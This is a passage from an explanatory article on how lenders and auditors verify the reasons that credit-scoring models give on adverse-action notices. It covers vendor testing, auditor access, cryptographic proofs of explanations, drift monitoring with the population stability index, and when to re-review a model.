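Many lenders buy their models, and some vendors won't reveal how the models work, but the lender is still responsible for the notices. The April guidance says that a bank might not get the code, data or method behind a model it buys, but that the same principles apply and outside parties can do the validation.

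FinRegLab lists questions a bank might ask a vendor before buying a model. For stated reasons, the most important are which explanation tools the vendor uses, how it tested the notices and what results it got. The bank should also ask how the vendor will tell it about updates. Good results from the vendor justify shortlisting the model, but the bank still has to test it on its own applicants, because a different reference group can produce different reasons.

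A bank can run a perturbation test without seeing inside the model, provided the vendor will score edited records and return their reasons. The number of records adds up quickly. Testing four reasons for each of 1,000 refused applicants, with 50 donors per reason, takes

$$1{,}000\times4\times50=200{,}000$$

scores. If the vendor charges for each one or limits the number, the bank should negotiate access for testing before it signs the contract. Small banks could share the cost, since regulators allow joint checks on vendors as long as each bank remains responsible for its own decision. Sharing makes particular sense here because one faulty table of reasons could affect applicants at every bank that uses the model, including many below the $30 billion line.

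#### How much an outside auditor can see

An auditor's conclusions depend on access.

| What the auditor gets | What it can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and applicants' files | Vague wording, wrong figures, and similar applicants with different reasons | Whether the model used the stated factors |
| The ability to score edited records | Whether each reason affects the score as the notice implies | Whether the lender uses the same model for real applicants |
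| The model, code, reference group and records of past decisions | Whether the auditor can reproduce notices that applicants received | Whether a factor causes people to default |

Whoever controls both the model and the explanation method can produce misleading explanations. An auditor should therefore choose its own cases, preferably from notices the lender has already sent, and recalculate them. A demonstration on cases the lender picked is weak evidence about the rest.

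Regulators have a related problem, because they can't study every detail of every model. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess argue that a summary of a model's average behaviour is generally an inefficient basis for regulation, and that a better explanation focuses on issues where the lender's interests differ from the regulator's, such as racial disparities. In their lending data, complex models with this kind of targeted oversight did better than simple models that a regulator could read in full.

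That argument is about regulating models, but a notice to an applicant has a different purpose. The lender should prepare separate explanations for the regulator and for applicants and test each for its purpose, because a good report to the regulator doesn't show that the notices are accurate.

#### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography can let others check a lender's scores and attributions without seeing its model's weights. The lender first publishes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if the model changed. For each decision, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the score and attributions came from the committed model and the agreed method. This would prevent the lender from using a different model to explain a refusal than the one that made it.

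In 2025, Chhavi Yadav and colleagues built proofs of this kind in *ExpProof* for versions of LIME applied to neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). The main limitation is that a proof can establish that LIME ran correctly, but not that LIME is a suitable method for finding the model's reasons. In the large credit study, LIME often chose features that mattered no more to the larger models than random ones did.

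The proof also doesn't check its inputs, so it won't detect another person's missed payment in the applicant's file or a badly chosen reference group. It won't detect an error in the later step that turns attributions into words either, unless it covers that step too. Cryptography could reduce how much an auditor has to trust the lender, but someone would still have to approve the method before the lender commits to it.

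### After the first notices go out

Approval covers the applicants, software and lending rules that existed when the tests were run, and all of these change. Some banks track how often each reason appears. According to FinRegLab, possible causes of a shift in these frequencies include a marketing campaign, new types of applicant, and changes in credit policy or the model.

Banks often measure shifts in a model's inputs with the population stability index, which works equally well for reasons. Let *e*<sub>i</sub> be the share of notices on which reason *i* came first at launch, and *a*<sub>i</sub> its share now:

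$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i(a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

| Leading reason | Share at launch | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent delinquencies | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Credit usage | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Too few established accounts | 15% | 25% | 0.051 |
| All others | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The total in this invented example is 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable, so an automatic alarm would not go off even though "too few established accounts" is now listed first in a quarter of notices, up from 15%. The lender should also set limits for individual reasons.

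To find the cause, it can run the original sample of applicants through the current system. If their reasons have changed, something in the system has changed. If they haven't, different people are probably applying, or people have changed their behaviour. For example, fewer old accounts among new applicants might mean that a campaign attracted younger customers.

The lender should also keep comparing similar applicants with similar scores, using the overlap measure from the original tests. A sudden drop in overlap can reveal a software fault that doesn't change how often each reason is given overall, such as one that swaps the reasons of two equal-sized groups.

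Complaints can reveal errors that none of these figures show, such as a notice listing a bankruptcy that never happened. Staff should record which reason each complaint concerns and whether the applicant was right. Ten upheld complaints about one reason deserve more attention than a hundred from people who are unhappy about being refused. But few complaints are weak evidence that the notices are accurate, because someone who receives a false but believable reason doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

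#### When to review again

Banks usually decide in advance which changes are significant enough to need another review. FinRegLab's examples are a new use for the model and a meaningful change in its inputs. For stated reasons, the list should be longer:

- a new explanation method, reference group, grouping or wording
- a new approval threshold, if the reference group consists of people who just passed
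- an update to the software that calculates scores or attributions
- retraining, even if the model's accuracy stays the same
- a shift in reasons, or a run of upheld complaints, beyond the agreed limit

Retraining is the easiest of these to miss. Many institutions let staff retrain a model within set limits without repeating the full validation. Those limits may be enough to protect its predictions, but equally accurate models can produce different reasons for the same person. The lender should at least regenerate the sample notices after each retraining and test any that have changed.

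If a review finds that applicants received false reasons, the lender needs to identify everyone affected and send corrected notices. It may also have to switch off the faulty system, but the 30-day deadline for notifying new applicants still applies. The approval record should therefore name a fallback, such as the previous model or a manual review, and someone should already have tested that the fallback can produce accurate reasons.
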